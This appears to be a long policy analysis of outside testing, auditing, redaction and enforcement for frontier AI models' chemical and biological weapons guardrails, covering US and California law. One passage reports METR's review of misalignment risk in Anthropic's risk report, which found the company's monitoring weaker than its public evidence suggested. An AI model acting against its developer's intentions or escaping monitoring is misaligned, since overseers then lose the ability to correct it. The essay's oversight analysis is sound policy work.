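| 1 September | 184 | The IVO has sent its next full report by now |

The government gets the report on day 0, so the company can't negotiate the wording before officials see it. The IVO can also report more often than every six months.

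The 14-day deadline applies only to describing the repair. The company could reply that it will extend the filters to contractors by December. The IVO could call this inadequate, and the company would then have to file that opinion with the government. But section 5 does not directly require the company to move faster. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so the system's strength depends heavily on those rules. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check whether the company had made the repair.

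A model's refusals can weaken within two months, as GPT-5.5's did, so six months is a long time between reports. The bill partly solves this by requiring an extra report within seven days if the IVO determines that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. The company and the IVO then have seven days each to respond, and the company must file the result with the government by day 21. The extra report only helps if the IVO keeps testing between its main reports. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who can then consider an emergency order.

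### The yearly audit and the continuing assessment

The FRONTIER Act would also require a yearly audit, under section 4(c).

| | Yearly audit, section 4(c) | Continuing assessment, section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the developer substantially complied with its own safety framework? | Are the framework, the monitoring and the guardrails adequate? |
| Who must have one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
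| Who does it | A third party with demonstrated competence; no licence needed | A licensed IVO |
| How often | Once a year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who gets the full report first | The developer | The developer and the government together |

Suppose a company's framework promises a biology test for every new model but no chemistry test, and the company runs each biology test on time. An auditor would correctly find that the company had complied fully with its framework. An IVO could conclude that the framework is inadequate without a chemistry test and recommend adding one.

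The audit would still be worth having. The auditor must examine a company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority to carry it out. The auditor must also describe any material departures from the framework and the reasons for them. An auditor with full access to records and systems could well have noticed that some users' conversations had no filter. Checking compliance also takes less scientific judgement than deciding how much risk is acceptable, so more firms could do it.

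The weakness is that a company with $4 billion in revenue over three years would need only the audit, however capable its models were. For such companies, a cheaper adequacy assessment limited to biological and chemical weapons would make more sense than none.

### California's verifiers and auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws about outside assessors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 covers independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 covers AI auditors more generally.

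GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, defines an IVO as an AI auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks that the state has designated on that basis. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria. It must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has people with enough technical expertise, and can manage conflicts of interest. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after a misleading application or a lapse in cybersecurity. Each IVO will report on its methods to the agency and the legislature every year.

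An earlier version of the bill would have had a state commission write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for compliance with the law and a higher one for advanced safety, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Legislators removed the commission and the standards in August, so the state will assess the verifiers but will not define what makes a model safe.

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system or model to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

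It is unclear how this applies to tests for biological and chemical misuse. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so an audit of its compliance would probably count. A test of how much virology a model knows probably would not, because it measures the model rather than the company's controls. A guardrail test is harder to classify. If the framework promises that a filter will stop requests about biological weapons, the developer arguably needs the filter to comply with SB 53, and a group such as SecureBio might have to register before selling a test of it.

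To register, an auditor mainly has to disclose its name, its certifications, the laws it audits under and the standards it uses. For each audit, it must then assemble a team with the specialised expertise needed, follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and state what it could not check. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The audit report goes to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to a regulator.

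Neither law by itself requires testing of any model. SB 813 states that it does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California. A press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary. AB 1405 controls who may conduct an audit but does not require anyone to have one.

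The laws would matter more if California later made audits mandatory. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step in building the infrastructure for such requirements, and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". Illinois already requires yearly audits under a law its governor signed in July 2026.

Virginia has studied a lighter option, a voluntary seal. A careful company could show the seal to its customers, but a developer that expected to fail could choose not to apply.

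### The objection about fragmented standards

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, opposed SB 813 in a letter two weeks before Newsom signed it. It argued that California was creating official verifiers before deciding which uses of AI need outside verification. It also feared that California's criteria would diverge from international standards, leaving companies that sell in many places with conflicting requirements. A committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC has already published more than 20 standards on AI. The Alliance would rather have governments build on those standards and require companies to run risk programmes and assess the impact of high-risk uses themselves.

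Conflicting requirements would be a problem if every state designated its own verifiers. A test of whether a model helps with a biological weapon should not have to differ from state to state. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards "to the extent practicable", which still allows differences.

For biological and chemical weapons, though, there is still no settled standard for guardrails, so California has little to diverge from, and waiting for one could take years. Companies' own assessments would not solve the problem that outside testing is meant to solve. OpenAI belongs to the trade group but supports SB 813, so the software industry is not united on the bill.

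The group's complaint about competence is more persuasive. SB 813 sets no minimum experience for an IVO and does not require independent validation of its methods. The agency could fix this in its criteria, for example by having applicants test a model with known weaknesses and report what they find.

A federal law might not remove the duplication. SB 813 and AB 1405 mostly place obligations on auditors, not developers, so they might survive the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. A verifier could then need a federal licence for one part of its work and California registration for another. The simplest solution would be for California to accept the federal licence.

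### A body run by the industry

AI companies could also create their own testing body. The closest organisation is the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on evaluations and guardrails but has no legal authority over its members. A consortium with a larger role could write common tests, run them on every member's models and share newly found weaknesses quickly. Its power would come from a contract, in which members might agree to delay a model's release after a bad result.

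American nuclear power companies similarly founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute inspects and rates its members' plants. The ratings affect what the companies pay for insurance, and a federal regulator can shut down a plant if the industry's own checks fail. AI companies have no federal regulator with comparable powers. A company could leave the consortium if it disliked its result, or avoid testing by never joining.

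The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that the AI industry would fund but not control. Companies would opt in and pay fees, and the clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits. The federation prefers private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have, in its view, made federal agencies less independent. But political appointees could also put pressure on a federal clearinghouse, for example over which auditors to accredit. And because participation is voluntary, the companies that most need an audit might not join.

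### Finding people who know both fields

Testing a model for weapons risk requires expertise in both AI systems and biological or chemical weapons defence. Few people know both fields well, so most testing bodies will have to build mixed teams.

Government institutes have an advantage in weapons defence because many specialists in chemical weapons already work in government laboratories, such as Britain's at Porton Down, and can handle classified information. CAISSI can also draw on other federal agencies through its task force. Hiring AI experts is harder, since AI companies can pay them much more, and CAISSI has recently lost staff. The British institute's larger budget should help, and its red-teamers have broken every system they tested, which suggests that a government body can recruit skilled people.

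Licensed verifiers could pay higher salaries. The FRONTIER Act would also let them subcontract parts of an assessment to specialist organisations, though they would remain responsible for the whole. A verifier staffed mostly by AI experts could hire SecureBio for the biology and perhaps a national laboratory for the chemistry. The Under Secretary could also form expert panels on particular risks to advise on licences, so that officials would not have to judge an applicant's expertise in chemistry by themselves. The bill's independence rules might exclude some people whose experience comes from AI companies.

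California's registered auditors will probably find this hardest. Most audits of AI systems will have nothing to do with weapons, so a typical firm has little reason to employ a virologist. AB 1405 requires suitable expertise for each audit, but the registry will have no separate certification for biology or chemistry. Accounting firms can meet the requirement by following their own profession's standards of competence, which were not written for work involving pathogens. An industry consortium, by contrast, would have plenty of AI experts and enough money to hire biologists, but specialists with government clearances might be unable to tell it much.

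The number of specialists needed may be smaller than it seems. Suppose five developers each need two assessments a year, and each assessment takes three chemical weapons experts four weeks:

5 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 120 weeks of work

At about 45 working weeks a year, that is fewer than three full-time people. A shortage would arise mainly if ten competing verifiers each tried to hire its own team. Sharing one small group of specialists would solve that, but every verifier would then miss whatever the group missed. Two groups that took turns with each developer would be safer, and for chemistry at least one should probably be in government, where much of the expertise already is.

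## Keeping testers independent and dangerous findings secret

Even a team that knows both AI and weapons defence can produce a poor assessment if the company controls what the team sees or publishes. Testers need enough access to judge a model's guardrails and enough independence to report a bad result. But a detailed account of how a guardrail failed could help an attacker, so testers also have to keep some findings secret. This makes their independence more important, because readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on the testers' judgment.

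### When a company chooses and pays its auditor

A developer usually chooses its outside testers and often pays them. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose the client, which hurts more in a small market. An auditor with two clients that each pay it $5 million a year would lose half its income if one left, whereas an accounting firm with thousands of clients would lose very little. Even if the company never asks for a false report, the auditor might choose an easier test or describe a serious weakness as a minor one.

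In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic to test its models and guardrails. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

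The research organisation METR took no payment for an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic that ended in October, though it accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Gyges nonetheless argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to the industry to be independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

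These ties have not stopped METR from criticising the company. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, is harder to answer, because a tester can't write a report without access.

### The experiment with pollution auditors

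The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

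The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system differed in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, which did not depend on what they reported.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements.
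- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were inventing numbers rather than measuring badly.

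Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution ordinarily varies between plants). This reduction was modest, but it came from changing only the auditors' incentives, and the plants that polluted most made most of the cuts. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show precisely how much each one contributed.

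### What carries over to AI

AI auditors would have the same reason to please a client, and the same remedies could apply. A government could collect fees from developers, pay all auditors from one fund and decide which auditor assesses which company. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would assign auditors in a similar way, but only to companies that volunteered.

Repeat checks are harder to use for guardrails than for pollution. A pollution reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second engineer can measure the same chimney a few weeks later. Two teams attacking the same guardrail might get different results because one was more skilful, so a difference wouldn't prove that either had been dishonest. A second team could at least rerun a fixed set of questions on the same version of the model and compare the results. For skilled attacks, a better check might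 be to occasionally give verifiers a model with known weaknesses, as California could do with applicants.

Random assignment also works less well with few participants. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but only a handful of companies would count as very large developers under the FRONTIER Act. If only two verifiers employ biologists, choosing between them by lottery achieves little. Rotating verifiers every few years would be more practical, although each new team would have to learn a complicated system, and more people would know its weaknesses.

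The plants in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could impose costly penalties, including closure. More accurate reports gave the plants a reason to pollute less because the regulator might act on the findings. The experiment therefore supports paying auditors independently, but it does not suggest that accurate reports would make AI developers more careful if nobody could act on the reports.

### What the FRONTIER Act says about money

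The bill before the US House of Representatives deals with some of these conflicts, but it lets developers choose their own auditors and verifiers.

| | Yearly auditor | Licensed IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires it | The developer | The developer |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | It must show independence from the AI industry; regulations set the details |
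| Fees | May not depend on the audit's results | No explicit rule in the bill |
| Disclosure | The audit report lists conflicts of interest and how the auditor handles them | It must report its funding and revenue sources and check its own staff and leaders for conflicts |
| Lawsuits after a catastrophe | No special protection | Immune except for wilful misconduct |

The rule on yearly auditors' fees bans bonuses for clean reports, but it doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor who wrote a critical one. The Gujarat experiment removed that pressure. The Under Secretary could write stricter rules for IVOs, since the bill requires regulations on conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office would also report to Congress every year on the IVOs' independence and what threatens it.

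Brundage and colleagues would go further. They propose standard terms of engagement to keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Congress could adopt a central fund like Gujarat's with few additions to the bill. The bill already has the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers to cover registration costs. A larger fee could also pay the IVOs, and the Under Secretary could then assign them. This would give more power to a political appointee, who might send a lenient verifier to a favoured company. Choosing among suitable IVOs by lottery would limit that danger, provided there were enough of them.

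### Near-total immunity for verifiers

If a model that an IVO assessed contributes to a catastrophe, the bill protects the IVO from all federal and state claims for losses from the catastrophe, as long as it held a licence when it did the assessment. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, so a business that lost only property would have no claim.

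The exception for wilful misconduct is very narrow. The bill borrows its definition from a law that protects vaccine makers and others in public health emergencies. The definition requires that the verifier acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly probable. The victim must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. A verifier that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules and guidance cannot be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

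The victims also can't demand the IVO's internal documents until it has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. If it does ask, they have to wait for the ruling. But evidence that a verifier had acted for a wrongful purpose would most likely be in those documents.

Some protection from liability makes sense, because a verifier that earns $10 million a year could not pay for a catastrophe that caused $10 billion in harm, and an insurer might refuse to cover it. Without protection, small non-profit groups with the best biologists might stay out of the market.

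Yet immunity this broad also covers gross carelessness. If an IVO copied last year's biology results into this year's report without running the tests, and did so out of laziness rather than for a wrongful purpose, the victims of a later attack would probably have no claim. The IVO might lose its licence, and the bill forbids it from knowingly making a material misstatement, but the section on verifiers sets no fine for doing so. The threat of losing its licence would deter an IVO that expects to stay in business much more than one about to close.

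A better rule would protect verifiers from claims over honest mistakes made with reasonable care, and allow claims for gross negligence up to a fixed amount that insurers would cover. Verifiers would still have a financial reason to do the work properly, but one error would not ruin them. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend protecting good-faith auditing, provided that the auditor follows established best practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability.

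The bill is also unclear about whether specialist subcontractors, such as a small group of biologists hired for one part of an assessment, share the IVO's immunity. It makes them "stand in the place of" the IVO and meet the same obligations, but doesn't explicitly give them immunity.

### How much an auditor can see

Independence is of little use to a tester who has only the company's account of what happened. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors must accept without verifying it themselves.

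| Level | How the auditors work | What they can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company | How a particular system performs | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole handles its risks | A near-term goal for leading developers |
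| AAL-3 | They take still less on trust and examine systems and decision-making more fully | The same with more confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | They test even the assumption that the company is honest | The company is not deceiving them about anything important | Not yet |

Suppose a developer claims that its biology filters run for every user. At AAL-1, auditors might attack the filters on a version the company supplied and report how well they worked. At AAL-2, they could also examine records and interview staff to find out which users the filters cover. At AAL-3, they might check the company's servers directly, in case the records were wrong. At AAL-4, they would have to be able to detect an unfiltered system that the company had deliberately hidden.

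Anthropic's lapse with its contractors shows why the difference between the first two levels matters. The company had not noticed the gap in its filters earlier, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. A reviewer who read only the company's documents or tested only the public version would also have missed it. An auditor at AAL-2 would have had a better chance of finding it.

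### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work in 2026 shows how much withheld evidence can matter. In August, Anthropic published a risk report with some material removed and gave METR access to an internal version. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the part on misalignment, the danger that a model itself acts against its developer's intentions. People using a model to make weapons is a different danger, but reviewing it raises much the same problems of access and secrecy.

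METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It did not think the report justified confidently ruling out misalignment. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR still had limited access and based its review solely on the internal report, so it could judge the company's argument but not check the facts behind it. The review probably belongs at AAL-1 on the scale Brundage and colleagues propose.

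Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but the public may never learn of a critical report that a company vetoes. Published reviews, taken together, could therefore give too favourable an impression even if each one is honest.

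Anthropic has since given up the veto. Under an arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that they can publish their conclusions without the company blocking them, though Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and publish reasoned conclusions. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company.

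A second METR review, published in November, tested how much the public can learn from a redacted report. It covered the risk from AI that speeds up AI research, and METR wrote it as part of its eleven-week assessment, which included about fifteen interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but concludes that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

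METR also published a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and Bot Mutiny reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report on this subject. In the public version, Anthropic said its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was accurate but conveyed much more certainty than the company had.

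Readers of the November review at least know how to interpret the missing text, because METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR has published similar statements before. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Any contract for a weapons-related test should include this right, since using it reveals nothing that would help an attacker.

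### What to publish and what to withhold

Redaction means removing sensitive passages from a document before publishing it. A report can also put them in a confidential annex, a separate part that only certain people may read. Imagine that an IVO finds a group of users whose conversations bypass a company's biology filters. It could divide its findings like this:

| Where | Who can read it | What it contains |
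|---|---|---|
| Public report | Anyone | The filters did not cover some users; how long this lasted; whether the repair worked; what kind of information is missing and why |
| Confidential annex | The company and the government | Which users, the technical cause and detailed test results |
| Secure premises | A few named testers and officials | The dangerous questions, the model's answers and any attacks that worked |

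The public version should usually wait until the company has fixed the weakness, but it should not wait indefinitely. Otherwise, a slow fix would keep bad findings from the public.

The FRONTIER Act allows redactions in an IVO's report only as far as "reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, personal privacy or the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Every guardrail is a mechanism for preventing risk, so a developer could use the last category to argue that any finding about a weak guardrail belongs in the annex. It would be better to allow redactions only of details that would help someone get past the guardrail.

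Some rules protect against abuse of redactions. The public report must describe the kind of information removed and justify removing it. If a federal or participating state official thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the original in private. A company could still hide a finding from the public for a while, but it could not easily hide it from the federal government, because the Under Secretary and the U.S. attorney general can get the full report and its supporting materials on request.

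Outsiders would have no similar way to challenge a redaction. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, with exceptions such as classified information and trade secrets. The bill exempts IVOs' reports, summaries and supporting materials entirely. The exemption prevents a clerk from releasing a dangerous annex by mistake, but it also covers harmless material, such as how long a company took to make a repair. Exempting only the annex would protect the dangerous details and let journalists request the rest.

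**Secure premises.** Some evidence is too dangerous to send by email. A developer can have testers read it in a locked room on a computer with no internet connection. The bill lets developers require yearly auditors to work on their premises and forbid them to take notes or remove materials. These limits reduce leaks, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a criticism if the company disputes it months later. Auditors could instead leave their notes in the locked room, where both they and the government could consult them.

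The security rules a developer sets for IVOs must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The clause doesn't mention public safety, and a list of dangerous answers may contain no trade secrets, so the Under Secretary will have to cover such lists in the rules on handling sensitive information. An IVO must also describe in its report any serious limit on what it could see, so there would at least be a record if a developer used security as an excuse to restrict access.

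A **security clearance** is a government's decision, usually after a background check, that a person may see classified information. Testers may need one to compare a model's answers with what a government knows about real weapons programmes. But getting a clearance can take months, foreign experts often can't get one, and people who hold one may be unable to explain their conclusions publicly. It seems sensible to have a few cleared specialists on each team and let the others do the unclassified work. The verification section of the FRONTIER Act does not require clearances.

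### Export law and good-faith testing

In the United States, keeping findings confidential creates a legal problem for testers. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that companies could break export-control laws by testing their own models carefully. These laws restrict transfers of sensitive goods and knowledge to foreigners, and under the "deemed export" rule a conversation inside the country can count as one. If an American tester in San Francisco shows a British colleague in the same office a model's answer about producing a controlled pathogen, the law may treat this as an export to Britain.

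Public information is generally exempt, but confidential test results are not. A model may also combine public facts into new information that is controlled. The results that testers have most reason to keep secret are therefore the most likely to need government permission.

Two sets of rules apply. The Commerce Department's rules cover knowledge with both civilian and military uses. They often require no licence for sharing biological technology with citizens of the 43 members of the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's rules cover military technology, including biological agents modified for military use. They require permission for almost any transfer to a foreigner, and their exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia leave out biological agents. Getting a first permission from either department can take a month or more, but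 companies often want to finish their tests within weeks.

American testers face another risk even when they work alone. The Commerce Department's rules forbid Americans to do anything they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. A tester who gets a model to describe steps towards a weapon, to show that its guardrails are weak, might worry about having broken that rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think such testing should not count as a violation, but the department had not said so explicitly when they wrote in December 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI complained to the White House that export controls were an obstacle to safety testing.

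A company can avoid the problem by using only American testers or by testing less. Both make the results worse, and using only Americans excludes many of the leading biosecurity experts. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that export law also gives developers a reason to test a model before release, since they might be responsible if a public model gave controlled information to a foreign user.

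The proposed remedy has two steps. First, the departments would issue guidance that confirms good-faith biological testing does not count as helping to make a weapon, explains which licences to use and guarantees quick decisions. They would then create narrow exemptions so that approved organisations could work with foreign specialists without a licence for each case. To qualify, an organisation might have to screen its staff, allow access only to people from low-risk countries, keep records for the government and accept periodic audits.

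The guidance should come first, because it would remove the worst uncertainty without letting anyone share more than the law already allows. The exemptions carry a small risk that someone will pass on dangerous knowledge under the guise of testing, and the records and audits are meant to catch this. Bloomfield and colleagues want the same changes for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, since companies usually run them at the same time as the biological ones.

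## Fines, lawsuits and emergency orders

When testers find a weak guardrail, the developer may still decide that fixing it costs too much. Punitive enforcement is meant to change that decision. Governments can fine a developer, victims can sue it, and under some proposals officials could order it to switch a model off. Fines and lawsuits work best against harms that are fairly common and that a company can pay for, but an attack with a weapon that a model helped build would be rare and could do more damage than any company could pay for.

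### How large a fine has to be

Economists usually judge a fine by its expected value:

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

A company that cares only about money will break a rule whenever it gains more than the expected penalty. Suppose a developer saves $20 million by leaving its biology filter off for some customers, and the state has a 10% chance of finding out. A $1 million fine would cost the developer $100,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter it. If better audits raised the chance of detection to 50%, a fine of just over $40 million would be enough.

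Companies also care about their reputations, so even a small fine can deter them somewhat. But guardrail violations may often go undetected, since outsiders seldom see which users a filter covers.

| Law or bill | Status | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enforcement from January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
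| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Enforcement due from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | At least $1 million per day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Up to $2 million per day; up to $20 million per day for defying a shutdown order |

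California and New York can fine a large developer for the same failures: not publishing a required document, making a statement the law forbids, not reporting an incident, or breaking its own framework (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025; New York State, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). Neither state lists following a weak framework as a violation.

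Legislators in both states had considered much larger fines. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that an earlier California bill capped fines at a percentage of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $500 million, the fine for a first violation could have reached $50 million, fifty times SB 53's limit.

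Daily fines add up faster. At $1 million a day, a year-long breach would cost $365 million. Anthropic's revenue had reached a yearly rate of $65 billion by October 2026, according to a headline accompanying Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), so a $365 million fine would equal about two days of revenue. A European fine of 3% of the same annual revenue would be $1.95 billion.

Whether a $365 million fine is enough to deter a breach depends on how much a company would save by committing one. If a company spends $20 billion a year running its models and filters add 1% to that, switching the filters off saves $200 million. The expected fine would exceed that saving only if the chance of detection were above about 55%.

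The yearly fine is small compared with the harm legislators had in mind. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, and $1 billion is almost three times the yearly fine. If each death counts as $10 million of harm, an attack that killed 10,000 people would do $100 billion of harm, which is more than 270 times the yearly fine.

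That mismatch matters less than it seems, because a fine for a missing guardrail only has to cost the developer more, on average, than the guardrail would, not match the harm of an attack. The state can also impose the fine before anyone attacks, so the rarity of attacks does not weaken it. Poor detection of missing guardrails does weaken it, as does a duty that requires too little.

The FRONTIER Act sets no fine for rejecting an IVO's recommendation, as long as the developer reports its decision honestly. The verification section's list of finable breaches also leaves out the duties to keep unredacted reports and show them to the government. The list instead includes a subsection that places no duty on developers, so this looks like a lettering mistake that Congress could easily correct.

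### Suing a developer after an attack

Negligence law could make a developer liable for a weak framework that SB 53 does not penalize. In 1932 an American court found a tugboat's owner careless for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) conclude from this case, in *Catastrophic Liability*, that a company must follow reasonable practice and not merely common practice. A jury could therefore find a developer negligent for omitting a cheap guardrail, even if the developer's framework never promised it and no competitor used it.

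The victims would also have to prove that the omission caused their injuries, usually by showing that this is more likely than not. Suppose 10% of would-be attackers succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it. Of every 15 successful attacks with the model, 10 would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference in any one case is a third. In general, if the model makes success r times as likely, that chance is:

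1 − 1/r

The probability that the model caused the harm exceeds one half only when r, the ratio of the risk with the model to the risk without it, is greater than two. Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.42 for typical laboratory tasks, which gives a probability of about 30%. The top of their range, 2.62, gives 62%. These figures are only a rough guide because laboratory tasks are not attacks, but they show how a developer could raise the risk considerably and still win in court.

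Records of what the attacker asked the model could be much stronger evidence than averages. But the developer holds those records and may not keep them long. Anthropic set a 30-day retention period for customer data from Fable 5, while an attacker might need many months to prepare. If someone runs an open-weight model at home, the developer has no records.

A developer would also argue that the attacker's own choice to commit a crime broke the chain of responsibility. According to PYMNTS, the original RAISE Act would have counted harm done through another person only if that person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable and a different design or better security could have prevented the harm. Nuclear law offers a precedent for holding the company responsible, since Kierans and colleagues report that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate.

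### Harm greater than a company's assets

Even a certain loss in court deters a company only up to what it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". Suppose a model creates a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so a guardrail that removed the risk for $200 million would be well worth buying. But if the developer has assets of $50 billion, its own expected loss is:

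0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

The developer would save money by leaving the guardrail out. If victims could prove causation only 30% of the time, its expected loss would fall to $15 million. A start-up with $100 million in assets would have an expected loss of at most $100,000, although its model could be just as dangerous. A company's assets also limit what it can pay in fines.

Liability still has advantages. Nobody has to list the right precautions in advance, and victims can get compensation. Liability also covers attacks below the thresholds in the American statutes. If a chemical attack killed five people and the damages came to $100 million, a large developer could pay in full, so the prospect of a lawsuit would give it the right incentive. Negligence law also applies to small developers and specialised models, which SB 53 does not cover.

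Insurance could fill part of the gap. If a law required it, money would be available even after a small company failed, and insurers could charge careless developers more or inspect developers before covering them. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear industry research, including work with judges, attorneys and insurers, which found that well-documented safety practices can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get.

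The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear companies' liability for radiological accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims should get paid quickly, but the cap does not reduce the damage an accident causes. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar cap as an incentive for AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards and obtain federal certification.

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, and there are none from AI-assisted biological attacks. They might charge far too much, refuse cover, or exclude weapons from their policies. Their assets are also limited, and a $1 billion policy would cover a thousandth of the harm in the example. An insured developer might also take less care because someone else would pay.

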